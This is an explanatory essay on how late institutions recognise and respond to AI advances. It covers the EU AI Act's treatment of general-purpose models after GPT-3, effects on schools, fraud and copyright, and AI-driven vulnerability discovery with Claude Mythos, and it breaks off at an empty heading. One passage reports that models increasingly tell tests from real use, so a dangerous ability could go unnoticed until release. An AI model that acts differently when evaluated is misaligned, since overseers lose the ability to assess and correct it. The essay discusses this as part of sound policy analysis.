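# The costs of recognising AI advances late, and how they compare with the costs of premature alarm

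## What does it mean to recognise an AI advance late?

Specialists can often see a new AI ability months or years before governments and other institutions act on it, and it is hard to say how much harm those delays do. In May 2020, researchers at OpenAI, an American AI company, showed that people could barely tell short news articles by its program GPT-3 from articles by human writers. The European Commission now enforces duties on makers of the most advanced programs of this kind, but those duties first applied on 2 August 2025, more than five years after the GPT-3 finding.

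GPT-3 is a large language model, a program that learns from a vast collection of text to predict what comes next, and can then write, translate or answer questions. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) introduced it with 175 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), about ten times as many as any comparable earlier model. Earlier systems usually needed thousands of examples and a new round of training for each task, whereas GPT-3 could attempt a task from a written instruction and a handful of examples. In one experiment, Americans tried to tell real news articles from machine-written ones. They were right 86% of the time when the machine-written articles came from a deliberately bad model, but only 52% of the time when they came from GPT-3, where guessing gives 50%. The paper also includes a section on misuse. A sceptic in 2020 could still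 point out that the model got facts wrong, repeated itself and did poorly on some tests of reading and inference.

Most people met the technology through ChatGPT, a free chatbot that OpenAI released on 30 November 2022. Much of what changed that month was the size of the audience. OpenAI had built the chatbot from a GPT-3.5 series model that finished training early that year, and had trained it further on sample conversations and human rankings of its answers (OpenAI, 2022). Few people at the company foresaw the reception. In an account that Willison (2023) quotes, the highest guess in an employee betting pool on first-week users was 100,000, and the chatbot reached a million in five days. *The inside story of ChatGPT* (Kahn, 2023) compares it with Netscape Navigator, through which most people discovered the internet after 1994, although web browsers had existed since 1990.

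### Four events and the delays between them

Four events come between a new AI ability and any protection against its misuse. First, someone demonstrates the ability in public. Then the institution that would have to act accepts that the ability is real. Next, the institution acts, for example by passing a law or funding a programme of repairs. Finally, the action takes effect, which can be long after it was approved.

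The *recognition lag* is the time from the public demonstration of an advance to its acceptance by the institution that would have to act. The *response lag* is the time from that acceptance until a measure takes effect. It includes the measure's *lead time*, which is how long a preparation needs, once begun, before it protects anyone. The rest of the response lag is spent on argument, drafting and bargaining.

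Economists have long divided delay in much this way. *Fiscal-Monetary Activism* (1972), a Brookings Institution paper on whether governments should try to steer the economy, quotes Milton Friedman on three lags, the first of which is between the need for action and the recognition of that need. Lumen Learning's *Policy Implications of the Neoclassical Perspective*, a textbook chapter, estimates that several months may pass before anyone realises the economy has a problem, that a central bank can then act quickly, and that its action may take another year or more to affect demand. The parallel is limited because economists measure delay from when the trouble starts, while the delay in recognising an AI advance is measured from its demonstration, which may come well before any harm. A year of disbelief can therefore turn out to have done no damage.

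Any of the three delays can make an institution late. Suppose that harm begins 24 months after the demonstration and that the one useful defence takes 12 months to build. The institution then has 12 months to believe the evidence and decide what to do. If it takes 18 months to believe the evidence, the recognition lag has made it late. If it believes the evidence at once but takes 18 months to decide what to do, the response lag has made it late. And if the defence takes 30 months to build, the institution would be late even if it started work on the first day. Better information would have helped much only in the first case.

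*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026) lists American measures that took 435, 445 and 664 days to get from proposal to enactment, compared with fewer than 100 days between the launches of OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. These delays are part of the response lag, since they began after someone in Congress had already proposed a measure on AI. The comparison is a little unfair, because the measures dealt with such things as a hydrology fellowship and training for procurement staff, and a new model version does not always bring an ability that calls for a new law. The date a measure takes effect can also be unclear. The EU duties of August 2025 bound companies for a year before the Commission could enforce them.

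*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) advises that security policy should respond to demonstrated abilities, but that labour policy can wait for measurable effects on jobs and wages. Waiting guards against retraining people for a shock that never comes. But *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026), an economic model of rapid AI adoption, estimates that retraining programmes and similar labour-market reforms have lead times of roughly 3 to 10 years. If that is right, help would reach displaced workers 3 to 10 years after the damage shows in the statistics.

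Speed is a poor measure of success by itself, because a law can arrive within weeks and still miss the problem. *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (2026), which deals with robots and other machines that act in the physical world, proposes measuring how long an institution takes to get from a verified signal to a relevant action, and considering that delay alongside what the action covers and what the institution is able to do.

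### Misses, false alarms and early warnings

Institutions can make two kinds of error. A *miss* is a failure to act on a real advance. A *false alarm* is an action or warning about an ability or harm that did not exist at the time and did not appear later.

People often confuse false alarms with a third category, *premature alarms*. A premature alarm is a warning given before the ability or harm it describes has appeared, whether or not it appears later. Suppose someone announces in March that the river will flood this week, and it floods in June. They predicted the flood correctly but got the date wrong, and the town may even have benefited from the early warning if it spent the spring raising the banks.

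Warnings that AI would help people make biological weapons show how hard it can be to tell a premature alarm from a false one. After the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, governments commissioned a series of scientific reports chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The first full edition, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), notes that one major company had raised its rating of the biological risk from its best model from "low" to "medium". By that company's scale, anyone who had sounded the alarm about its earlier models was premature. It is not yet clear whether the alarm was also false. During 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons, but it is still hard to tell how far the need for materials and laboratory skill holds novices back.

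Nobody can tell a premature alarm from a false one when it is raised. The difference usually becomes clear later, but not always. If a warning leads to precautions that work, the harm doesn't occur and the warning looks false in retrospect.

### What lateness can cost

The costs of a miss, or of acting late, fall into four kinds:

- Harm that preparation would have reduced. Bengio counted sexual images made with AI without the subject's consent among the well-established harms in January 2025; the EU's ban on AI systems that generate them has applied only since 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.
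- Options that closed. Developers cannot recall an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone may download, once they have released it, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, point out.
- Rules written in haste. A long wait between proposal and enactment can force hurried action later, according to *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*.
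- Benefits forgone. A laboratory that distrusts an AI tool that works goes without the results the tool would have given it.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) draws on the history of the internet to argue that early choices about design and governance have lasting effects that are hard for later policy to change. This is a reason to act while the choices are still open. It is equally a reason to worry about adopting a bad rule early, since that would last too.

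### Why every estimate needs a counterfactual

The cost of a delay is the difference between what happened and what would have happened had the institution acted earlier. The second, the *counterfactual*, cannot be observed, so the record alone does not show the cost. *Fiscal-Monetary Activism* quotes a similar complaint by Friedman about economic policy, that officials have a limited ability to predict both how the system will behave if they do nothing and what their action will do.

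Models can supply the missing side of the comparison, but the results depend on their assumptions. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* simulates a policy delay of more than two years, in which labour's share of income falls by over 40%, and a delay of half a year, in which the share stays above 40%. The slow case also has much smaller transfers to households than the fast one (0.03 against 0.10 on the model's scale), so comparing the two cannot show how much of the damage came from the delay.

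Three tests help to separate the cost of late recognition from the cost of something else:

1. Was a useful measure available at the time?
2. Would it have worked?
3. Was recognition what held it up?

The claim that governments let machine-written propaganda spread by ignoring GPT-3 assumes that earlier action would have reduced it. The claim is fairly strong on whether a remedy was available, because programs for detecting machine-written text already existed in 2020. It is much weaker on whether the remedy would have worked. Brown and colleagues could say only that such programs may do better than human readers, and they called automatic detection a promising area for future research. Five years later, Bengio reported that moderately sophisticated actors could usually get round watermarks, the hidden marks that identify AI content, and that there was still limited evidence on how common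 or effective AI manipulation was. Ignoring GPT-3 may have done real harm, but both the extent of the harm and the effectiveness of the remedy are uncertain.

An international panel had treated the harm from the sexual images as established almost two years before the EU ban applied, so disbelief cannot explain that part of the delay. Bengio and colleagues distinguish institutions that have yet to appreciate the scale of AI advances from those that struggle to build the technical capacity to deal with them. They add that competition between companies and poor coordination between governments cause trouble even when evidence is available. Recognising the advances earlier would have helped the first group of institutions, but might have changed very little for the second.

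The same three questions apply to the hacking ability that drew wide attention with Anthropic's model Claude Mythos in 2026, the uptake of AI in science, and the policy response to GPT-3.

### The evidence dilemma

People looking back have to deal with counterfactuals, while an official who has to decide now faces what Bengio and colleagues call the *evidence dilemma*. AI systems gain abilities quickly, but evidence about their risks is slow to appear and hard to assess. Policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that are ineffective or harmful, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed. Bengio and colleagues attribute the dilemma to gaps in scientific understanding and to developers knowing a good deal about their systems that outsiders do not.

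Bengio had already made this point in slightly different terms in the 2025 edition. He wrote that early measures might prove ineffective or unnecessary, but that waiting could leave society unprepared or even make mitigation impossible, for instance if AI abilities jumped suddenly. The later wording makes acting too early a more serious mistake, because an unnecessary measure that becomes entrenched keeps wasting effort and may block a better one.

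The first edition illustrated its own argument by going out of date within weeks of being written. Its 96 experts finished writing on 5 December 2024. Before the report came out in January 2025, OpenAI announced results for a new model, o3, including a breakthrough on a test of abstract reasoning that many experts, Bengio among them, had until recently thought out of reach. Bengio had to add a note at the front telling readers that AI had gained abilities since the text was written.

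The 2026 edition illustrates the risk of acting early with rules that set a company's duties by the amount of computing power used to train its model. Training compute was a reasonable proxy for a model's capability when bigger training runs were the main way to improve models. Developers have since found that they can also improve results by letting a trained model compute for longer on each question, and a threshold based on training compute may miss that improvement.

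Neither edition recommends particular policies, and the dilemma as stated includes no rule for weighing one risk against the other. Bommasani and colleagues ease the dilemma somewhat by arguing that policymakers should use evidence from prediction, modelling, adversarial testing and historical comparison as well as observed harm. An institution could then accept an advance as real before anyone has been hurt. A critic could reply that weaker evidence would produce more false alarms.

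Bengio describes another partial solution, in which companies and governments agree in advance on what they will do if certain evidence appears, or require developers to show that a model is safe before they release it. This removes most of the deliberation from the response lag. It doesn't add lead time, so it is better suited to measures that work within days, such as restricting access to a model, than to measures that take years. It also depends on tests that detect the dangerous ability, and Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so such an ability could go unnoticed until after release.

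## What did the slow policy response to GPT-3 cost?

The first EU duties came five years after GPT-3, but the drafting history suggests that officials' disbelief in the technology was not the main reason. EU governments were discussing a definition of general-purpose AI by November 2021, and most of the wait after that was the time it normally takes to pass a very large law. Accepting the evidence sooner might have brought the duties forward by some months, probably no more than half a year. The losses anyone can document are fairly modest, and the clearest of them fell on copyright holders, teachers and students.

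### How general-purpose AI got into the AI Act

The Commission, the EU's executive, drafts EU laws. The Council, where ministers from the member states vote, and the directly elected Parliament then each amend the draft and adopt a position. Negotiators from all three institutions then bargain over a common text in talks called the trilogue.

The European Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021, eleven months after the GPT-3 paper. Its *Proposal for a Regulation laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2021) sorted uses of AI into four levels of risk, from unacceptable to minimal. Uuk (2026), in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*, contrasts a program that screens job applicants, which could face strict obligations, with a spam filter, which would not. Sorting by use works for a program with one job, but GPT-3 could draft a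 sales pitch or answer a medical question. Coulter and Mukherjee, in the Reuters report *Behind EU lawmakers’ challenge to rein in ChatGPT and generative AI*, found the word "chatbot" only once in the proposal's 108 pages. The proposal's references to AI-generated content mostly concerned deepfakes, which are images or audio that impersonate people.

Outsiders pointed out the gap within four months. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI and employs Uuk, submitted its *FLI Position Paper on the EU AI Act* (2021) on 4 August. Uuk recalls that the institute and others warned in that consultation that the proposal did not address general-purpose AI.

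On 10 August, Clarke, Whittlestone and colleagues (2021), researchers at Cambridge and Valencia, published *Submission of Feedback to the European Commission’s Proposal for a Regulation*, which mentioned GPT-3 by name. If a firm trained a general language model a little further and sold it for making decisions in hospitals or courts, the proposal left it unclear whether the legal duties fell on that firm or on the original developer. Clarke and colleagues thought this could create loopholes. They also noted that a digital assistant giving medical, legal or financial advice did not seem to fit any of the eight high-risk areas, and that the Commission would have no power to add a ninth. They urged it to deal with general-purpose systems "now, before these systems become more dominant in the market".

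The Council of the EU first responded with a compromise draft, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), which Slovenia circulated on 29 November 2021 while it held the rotating presidency. Under a new Article 52a, selling or using a general-purpose system would not in itself trigger any of the law's requirements. Open Future's *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021) reproduces the accompanying recital, which described these systems as performing generally applicable functions such as question answering and translation. A company that put one to a high-risk use under its own name would take on the duties itself.

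That arrangement is defensible, because a company that ranks job applicants with a language model knows what it is using the model for, and the developer may not. But the company usually can't see how the developer trained the model, so it would struggle to meet any duty that depends on the training data.

Critics kept objecting in 2022. The Future of Life Institute's *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022) cited a warning from ALLAI, an organisation for responsible AI, that leaving general-purpose AI out of the Act risked stifling innovation. Open Future's *Future of Life Institute’s paper on GPAI* (2022) quotes the institute's argument that such software can spread to new areas "much faster than the EU can adopt new acts". In June, Shrishak and Uuk (2022), in *The EU AI law will not be future-proof*, complained that the Council's draft now had an article on general-purpose AI but still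 did not address the harms.

Companies were also lobbying EU officials. Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Lobbied E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, reported that OpenAI had pressed them to weaken the AI Act while publicly calling for stronger safeguards. The evidence included a seven-page paper from September 2022, whose central claim, quoted in eDiscovery Today's *OpenAI Lobbied* (2023), was that "By itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system". Microsoft and Google had already argued that the heaviest duties should fall on companies that set out to use AI for risky purposes. In a statement reprinted in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Lobbied for Amendments to EU’s AI Act*, OpenAI replied that policymakers had asked for its views and that both the law and the technology had changed since.

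The Council adopted its position on 6 December 2022, six days after the release of ChatGPT. By then it had dropped the blanket exemption. Its *Council of EU: General Approach on AI Act* (2022) would apply certain high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems that other companies might build into high-risk products. The requirements would apply only after the Commission had consulted, carried out a detailed impact assessment and written a further legal act setting out how they applied.

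The Parliament was the last to act. In February 2023 Dragoș Tudorache, one of its two lead negotiators, told Reuters that generative AI was "not going to be covered" in depth. By then ChatGPT had reached an estimated 100 million monthly users, according to *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024).

Two months later the Parliament's negotiators rewrote that part of the law in 11 days. Coulter and Mukherjee based their account on interviews with four lawmakers and two other people close to the talks. On 17 April Tudorache and the other lead negotiator, Brando Benifei, proposed making companies disclose any copyrighted material they had used to train generative systems. The group rejected a stricter proposal from the conservative member Axel Voss to make companies get permission from rights holders first, and decided against classing the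 models as high-risk. Tudorache said afterwards that the members had agreed more easily than expected.

The Parliament adopted its full position in June 2023, and the trilogue that followed was harder. Gstrein and colleagues report that several governments, including those of France, Germany, Italy and Spain, challenged the Parliament's approach that autumn. General-purpose AI was among the most controversial subjects, and negotiators needed a 36-hour session in December to reach a deal. After the remaining formalities, the Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, according to the Council of the EU's *Timeline*.

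Since 2 August 2025 every developer of a general-purpose model has had to document it, pass information to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material. Developers of free and open-source models have lighter obligations. Developers of the most capable models must also test them for dangerous behaviour, protect them from hackers and report serious incidents.

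The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026. It can inspect models, restrict their sale and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In October, Euronews described incidents at AI laboratories as the first test of the rules (*EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). By late November, the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

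### When did the EU recognise the advance?

The EU's recognition lag has no single end date because three institutions had to accept the advance, and they did so at different times. The table gives three plausible end dates, with the lag counted in calendar months from May 2020.

| What counts as recognition | Recognition lag | From recognition to duties (August 2025) | From recognition to enforcement (August 2026) |
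|---|---|---|---|
| A Council draft defines general-purpose AI (November 2021) | 18 months | 45 months | 57 months |
| The Council accepts that some duties should apply (December 2022) | 31 months | 32 months | 44 months |
| The Parliament's negotiators draft specific duties (April 2023) | 35 months | 28 months | 40 months |

November 2021 is a reasonable date for recognition if the term means only accepting that the systems exist and can do many things, since the Slovenian draft did that, although it then exempted them. The argument for April 2023 is that nobody had been ready to put duties directly on developers before then. Even if recognition is dated to April 2023, the latest of the three dates, the EU took longer to get from recognition to enforceable rules than it had taken to recognise the advance.

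Tudorache's remarks in February 2023 also suggest less disbelief than they first seem to. Tudorache set generative AI aside as "another discussion", one for some other law, and claimed to fear Big Brother more than the Terminator. Someone can hold that view while fully accepting that ChatGPT works. That winter, the Parliament did not yet see language models as belonging in this law, and ChatGPT's popularity changed its view.

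### Would earlier recognition have brought the duties forward?

If the Commission, the Council and the Parliament had all accepted the warnings of August 2021 at once, they would probably have added a chapter on general-purpose models to the AI Act. That chapter would then have had to wait for the rest of the Act, which also covered police use of face recognition, social scoring and AI in hiring. The Council took almost 20 months to settle its position on the whole package. The Parliament took almost 26 months, including 11 days to write the new provisions on generative AI.

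Earlier recognition could have shortened the trilogue. If the three institutions had been arguing about general-purpose models since 2021, they might have settled the matter before the last night of negotiations. The trilogue lasted about six months, from June to December 2023, and negotiators had many other disputes to resolve, so an earlier start could have saved at most about half a year there. The rewrite may also have delayed the Parliament by a few weeks in the spring.

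Disbelief explains none of the delay after the deal. Legislators gave developers a year from the Act's entry into force to prepare, and made the Commission wait another year before it could enforce anything. They still set an earlier date for the rules on general-purpose models than for most of the Act, which was to apply from August 2026. Models on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, more than seven years after the GPT-3 paper.

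The best argument that recognition mattered more than this is that the EU, if convinced, could have passed a short, separate law on general-purpose models in 2021 or 2022. Short laws can move quickly. In 2026, the Council gave final approval to a set of amendments to the AI Act 108 days after adopting its position on them. But those amendments gave companies something they wanted by postponing the high-risk duties. New duties on some of the world's largest technology companies would have met much more resistance. OpenAI lobbied even though it knew better than anyone what GPT-3 could do.

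Waiting may have made that resistance stronger. Clarke and colleagues had wanted rules before general-purpose systems dominated the market, and by the time of the trilogue Microsoft had put $13 billion into OpenAI. Companies would have had less to lose if the law had been negotiated in 2021. We can only guess how much stricter it would have been, because Microsoft and Google were already lobbying on the issue before ChatGPT existed.

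### Did the law adapt well?

Uuk argues that people spotted the regulatory gap early, successive Council presidencies worked on it, and the legislature revised its own proposal while the technology was changing. ChatGPT made the problem "politically impossible to ignore", but it did not reveal it. Uuk therefore considers it incomplete to say that ChatGPT caught the EU off guard and proved that regulators are always a product cycle behind. The EU's work resulted in a dedicated regime for general-purpose models, an AI Office of more than 125 people to run it, and a code of practice that lets officials update what they expect of developers without reopening the law.

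The dates support a good deal of this. The Council adopted its position six days after ChatGPT appeared, too soon for the chatbot to have prompted an agreement among the member states. So ChatGPT did not cause governments to move from exempting general-purpose AI to accepting some duties for it. The final law is also much closer to what critics in 2021 wanted than the Commission's proposal was.

The claim is weaker for 2021. Uuk counts the Slovenian draft as the first move because it suggested that general-purpose AI might need separate treatment, but the treatment it proposed was an exemption. Uuk and Shrishak had written in June 2022 that the new article failed to address the harms. The two judgements are compatible, since an article that exempts a category still gives later negotiators something to amend. But someone reading the draft in 2021 would have had no reason to think the gap was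 closing.

The Parliament is a bigger problem for Uuk's account. Three months after ChatGPT came out, its lead negotiator still planned to leave generative AI mostly aside, and Gstrein and colleagues write that the popularity of such systems surprised EU legislators in 2023. Without that surprise, the final law might have looked like the Council's version, with duties that depended on an impact assessment and a further legal act. Those duties would probably have taken effect later than August 2025. The EU adapted well partly because of lucky timing. If ChatGPT had come out in 2024, after the deal on the law, the Parliament would have had no open draft to rewrite.

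Uuk contributed to the provisions and so also has an interest in how they are judged, but grants that the law's effectiveness remained unproven until enforcement began. A few months of information requests are not enough to show whether the law works.

### What would earlier duties have changed?

The duties are rather specific, so whether they would have done any good in the meantime depends on the harm.

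Copyright is the clearest case. Getty Images was suing over the image generator Stable Diffusion by early 2023, and OpenAI was refusing to give details of the data behind its software. Requiring companies to publish a summary of their training material needs no new technology, and it would have given rights holders information they could not get otherwise. They had no such summaries until August 2025, and may have to wait until August 2027 for those covering older models. A summary published that late can't change what the company copied, though it may still help in court. The loss of information is documented, but how much money it cost authors and photographers depends on how judges would have used that information.

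The case is weaker for the safety duties, because other arrangements already did some of the same work. In July 2023 seven leading AI companies promised the White House that they would test their systems for security problems before release and share information about risks, according to Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024). The UK set up its AI Safety Institute that November. An earlier EU duty would have added only the extra compliance that comes from a legal requirement, which is harder to break than a voluntary promise.

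Some harms would have happened even if policymakers had responded faster. Gstrein and colleagues mention lawyers in the United States and South Africa who filed documents citing court cases that a chatbot had made up. In the best-known American example, the judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 under existing court rules. The GPT-3 paper had already reported that the model got facts wrong, but lawyers who don't check their citations are unlikely to have read the developer's technical documentation.

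### How much attention did other legislatures pay?

Lawmakers in many countries paid much more attention to AI after ChatGPT's release. Members of the US Congress proposed 181 bills on AI in 2023, up from 88 the year before, according to the research institute Stanford HAI. Mentions of AI in the legislative proceedings of 80 countries rose from 1,247 to 2,175.

Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance* (2025), the institute's next edition, counts mentions differently. Across 75 countries, it gives 1,557 mentions for 2023 and 1,889 for 2024, a rise of 21.3%. Combining the two editions' figures would instead show a fall in 2024, so each series is usable only by itself. Both series show an increase.

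Suter, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *When Politicians Talk AI*, studied parliamentary speeches from 2014 to 2024 in the US Congress, the European Parliament, Singapore and Switzerland. They found that discussion of AI rose steeply in all four after ChatGPT's release, driven mainly by concerns about ethics and regulation. American politicians talked more about defence, and Singaporean politicians more about innovation and the workforce.

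CAIS's *How the European Parliament discussed Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a summary from a German research institute, describes a study by Anne Goldmann and Sandra Plümer of the Parliament's documents between 2020 and 2024. They found that the Parliament's narratives about AI hardly changed, even after ChatGPT. Throughout the period it presented AI as something that governments could manage and should regulate together. This is consistent with the earlier finding if members talked about AI much more often while saying broadly the same things. It also fits the drafting history, because a Parliament that already believed in regulating AI could add a new class of models in 11 days without changing its outlook. ChatGPT may still have affected the law, since the same belief in regulation was compatible with leaving language models out in February and adding them two months later.

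The US Congress passed one of the 181 AI-related bills proposed in 2023. Across 128 countries, the number of AI-related laws passed fell from 39 in 2022 to 28 in 2023, and Stanford HAI classed only two of the 28 as mainly about AI. US agencies moved faster, issuing 25 AI-related regulations in 2023 and 59 in 2024, although many of these mention AI only in passing. None of these counts measures how well the laws and regulations protected people.

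Governments were also interested in AI before GPT-3's release in 2020. Of the 75 national AI strategies that Stanford HAI counted, 24 came out in 2019. But a government could be enthusiastic about AI in general without having a view on language models.

### Who acted before ChatGPT?

At least two governments took binding action on advanced AI before ChatGPT was released. On 7 October 2022, almost eight weeks before the release, the US Commerce Department restricted exports to China of the most advanced AI chips and of equipment for making them. The chip restrictions took effect two weeks later. The department already had the legal authority, so it did not need a new law from Congress.

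The American controls show that a response lag can be very short, but they are weak evidence that Washington had recognised what GPT-3 could do. The department's stated concerns were military systems, weapons of mass destruction and surveillance. Its rules limited how fast a chip could calculate and exchange data with other chips, and were not based on any assessment of what a language model could write. Banning chip sales to China also did nothing to help American teachers or European photographers. Even the ban was incomplete at first. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, soon offered Chinese customers a chip with slower connections that fell below the threshold, and the department needed another year to write rules that covered it.

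China's rules on "deep synthesis", meaning realistic machine-made images, audio and text, came into force on 10 January 2023. Its internet regulator had published a draft a year earlier, so ChatGPT cannot have prompted them. The rules require providers to verify users' identities, moderate content and get consent before altering someone's face or voice. They respond directly to machine-made content, and they show that a government could have had such a measure ready by the time the public began using these tools.

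### What did schools and universities lose?

Any cost to schools should be counted from ChatGPT's release rather than GPT-3's in 2020. OpenAI at first admitted GPT-3 users from a waiting list and charged them for access, so very few pupils could have used it for homework. ChatGPT was free and came out in the middle of a school year.

Schools quickly accepted that ChatGPT worked. New York City's education department, which runs the largest US school district, blocked it on school networks and devices in early January 2023, about five weeks after its release. Sciences Po, a university in Paris, told students they could face expulsion for using it without saying so. New York dropped its ban in May, when the schools chancellor, David Banks, wrote that fear had led the city to overlook the tool's potential. The ban probably did little good or harm, since pupils could still use ChatGPT at home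 or on their phones, and teachers lost only about four months of using it in class.

Advice was slower to arrive. UNESCO, the UN agency for education, surveyed more than 450 schools and universities in the spring of 2023 and found that fewer than 10% had a policy or formal guidance on generative AI. UNESCO didn't publish its own guidance until September. Most teachers had to improvise for the rest of that first school year, and some did it badly. In May an instructor at Texas A&M University–Commerce pasted students' essays into ChatGPT and asked whether it had written them, which it cannot reliably tell. The instructor threatened to fail the class, and the university held back some diplomas while it investigated. The university later said that nobody had failed or missed graduation as a result.

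A field experiment in Turkey suggests that students can learn less when they use a chatbot without guidance. In *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* (2024), Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave nearly a thousand high-school students different kinds of help with mathematics practice. Students with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4 did 48% better on the practice problems than a control group without one, but 17% worse on a later exam taken unaided. Other students used a version with teachers' instructions built in, which gave hints rather than answers. They did 127% better than the control group in practice and about as well in the exam.

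So good guidance can help a lot, but schools could not have had all of it earlier. The hint-giving tutor ran on a model that came out in March 2023, and nobody had evidence that it worked until the experiment. But a ministry that took GPT-3 seriously in 2021 could have told schools, without waiting for an experiment, to keep some writing in the classroom, to ask students about their essays in person, and never to punish anyone based on a chatbot's output. Late recognition explains at least part of the harm in this case, because a few pages of advice need no legislation and almost no lead time. The delay probably caused most of a school year of avoidable confusion. Nobody has measured how that confusion affected learning, and the Turkish result can't be scaled up to whole school systems because it came from one subject in one school.

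### Would there have been less fraud and impersonation?

GPT-3 could write letters convincing enough to use in scams. Gstrein and colleagues list possible abuses of general-purpose AI, including large-scale phishing, in which criminals trick people into handing over passwords or money. There is very little evidence that earlier regulation would have reduced such crime.

American consumers reported losing $8.8 billion to fraud in 2022, over 30% more than the year before, according to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. Reported losses rose 14% in 2023, ChatGPT's first full year, to just over $10 billion, and another 25% in 2024, to $12.5 billion. Losses to impostors, the category where fluent machine-written messages ought to help most, went from $2.6 billion in 2022 to $2.7 billion in 2023 and just under $3 billion in 2024. Total losses were therefore growing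 fast before the public had ChatGPT, and grew more slowly in the year after. The agency's totals don't separate scams that used AI from those that didn't, and many victims never report their losses, so AI could have increased fraud in ways the totals don't show. But the totals do rule out the simplest explanation, that fraud began growing quickly because governments had ignored GPT-3.

It is also hard to name a measure that would have helped. Fraud was already a crime everywhere. The EU's duties apply to developers, and making them summarise their training data does not hinder scammers. Having models refuse suspicious requests might, but a criminal can switch to an open-weight model and remove the safeguards. China's rules on identity checks and consent address impersonation more directly, and a careful study of whether it fell there after January 2023 would come closest to testing whether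 such rules work.

Voice impersonation has a clearer remedy but a weaker connection to GPT-3, which produced only text. In January 2024, voters in New Hampshire received automated calls that imitated President Biden's voice and told them not to vote in the state's primary. Less than three weeks later, the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American telephone companies, ruled that a 1991 law against unsolicited calls with an artificial voice covered AI-generated voices. It could have issued that ruling years earlier with little effort. An earlier ruling probably would not have stopped the calls, because the consultant behind them also disguised the number they came from, which was already illegal.

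## What did the late response to AI hacking ability cost?

American officials responded to AI hacking ability much sooner than the EU responded to GPT-3. Anthropic, an American AI company, announced a model with exceptional hacking ability on 7 April 2026, and within a month the White House was circulating a draft order on reviewing such models before release. But the government had no established procedure for acting on the danger, and software maintainers could not fix flaws as fast as AI was finding them. The documented costs so far are a 19-day shutdown of two leading models and a large backlog of unfixed flaws. There is little evidence yet of successful attacks that a faster government response would have stopped.

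### How do people find and fix a vulnerability?

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker could use, perhaps to read private files or take control of a computer. Large programs contain many unnoticed flaws. These do no damage until someone finds them, so the harm they do depends largely on who finds them first.

A security researcher who finds a software flaw usually checks that it is real, writes a short demonstration of it and privately tells the maintainers (the company or volunteers who look after the code). The maintainers then write, test and release a repair, called a patch. The flaw also gets an entry in a public catalogue, CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), so that people who run the software know to install the patch. Under coordinated disclosure, the usual arrangement, the researcher keeps quiet for a fixed period, often 90 days, and then publishes the flaw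 whether or not a patch exists. The deadline stops maintainers from ignoring the report.

Attackers who find the same flaw on their own can strike before there is a patch. This is called a zero-day attack because the maintainers have had no days to prepare. Attackers can also strike after the patch comes out, since publication shows them where to look and many users are slow to install updates. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports figures from the security firm VulnCheck showing that the median time from a flaw's publication to its first use in an attack fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. Another firm, CrowdStrike, found that where someone had published a working demonstration, 88% of attacks began within 48 hours.

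AI also makes it more dangerous to keep a flaw private while it is being fixed, because another model's search is increasingly likely to find the same flaw. If the chance of somebody else finding it were 1% a day (an invented figure), the chance would be about 26% over 30 days and about 60% over 90 days. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) reports that such rediscoveries are becoming more common, and concludes that nobody can now expect a flaw to stay private for months. From January 2027 the company will wait only 30 days before publishing serious flaws, and 45 days for the rest. A shorter deadline increases the risk that a flaw will be published before its maintainer can write a patch. Anthropic says it will agree to longer timelines for software that is hard to update, such as the programs that run critical infrastructure.

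### What could Claude Mythos Preview do?

Anthropic said Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit vulnerabilities by itself, better than all but the most skilled human researchers, as Quartz (2026) reported. Exploiting a flaw means turning it into a working attack, which often takes more skill than noticing it. The company also said the model had already found thousands of high-severity flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Begins Project Glasswing to Hunt Software Flaws With AI*.

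Anthropic did not release the model to the public. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave early access to about 50 organisations, including Apple, Microsoft, Google, Cisco, JPMorgan Chase and the Linux Foundation, so that they could search their own code for flaws before attackers had anything comparable. It also committed up to $100 million in usage credits. By early June these partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), which also announced access for about 150 more organisations, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare.

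Companies have an interest in making the models they sell sound powerful, and VulnCheck wondered early on whether Glasswing was mostly marketing. The best early evidence against that came from Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, which reported fixing more security bugs in April with Mythos than in the previous 15 months combined. The ability was not entirely new, since earlier models had been improving at the same work and Anthropic itself presented Mythos as part of a long trend.

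### How did the US government respond?

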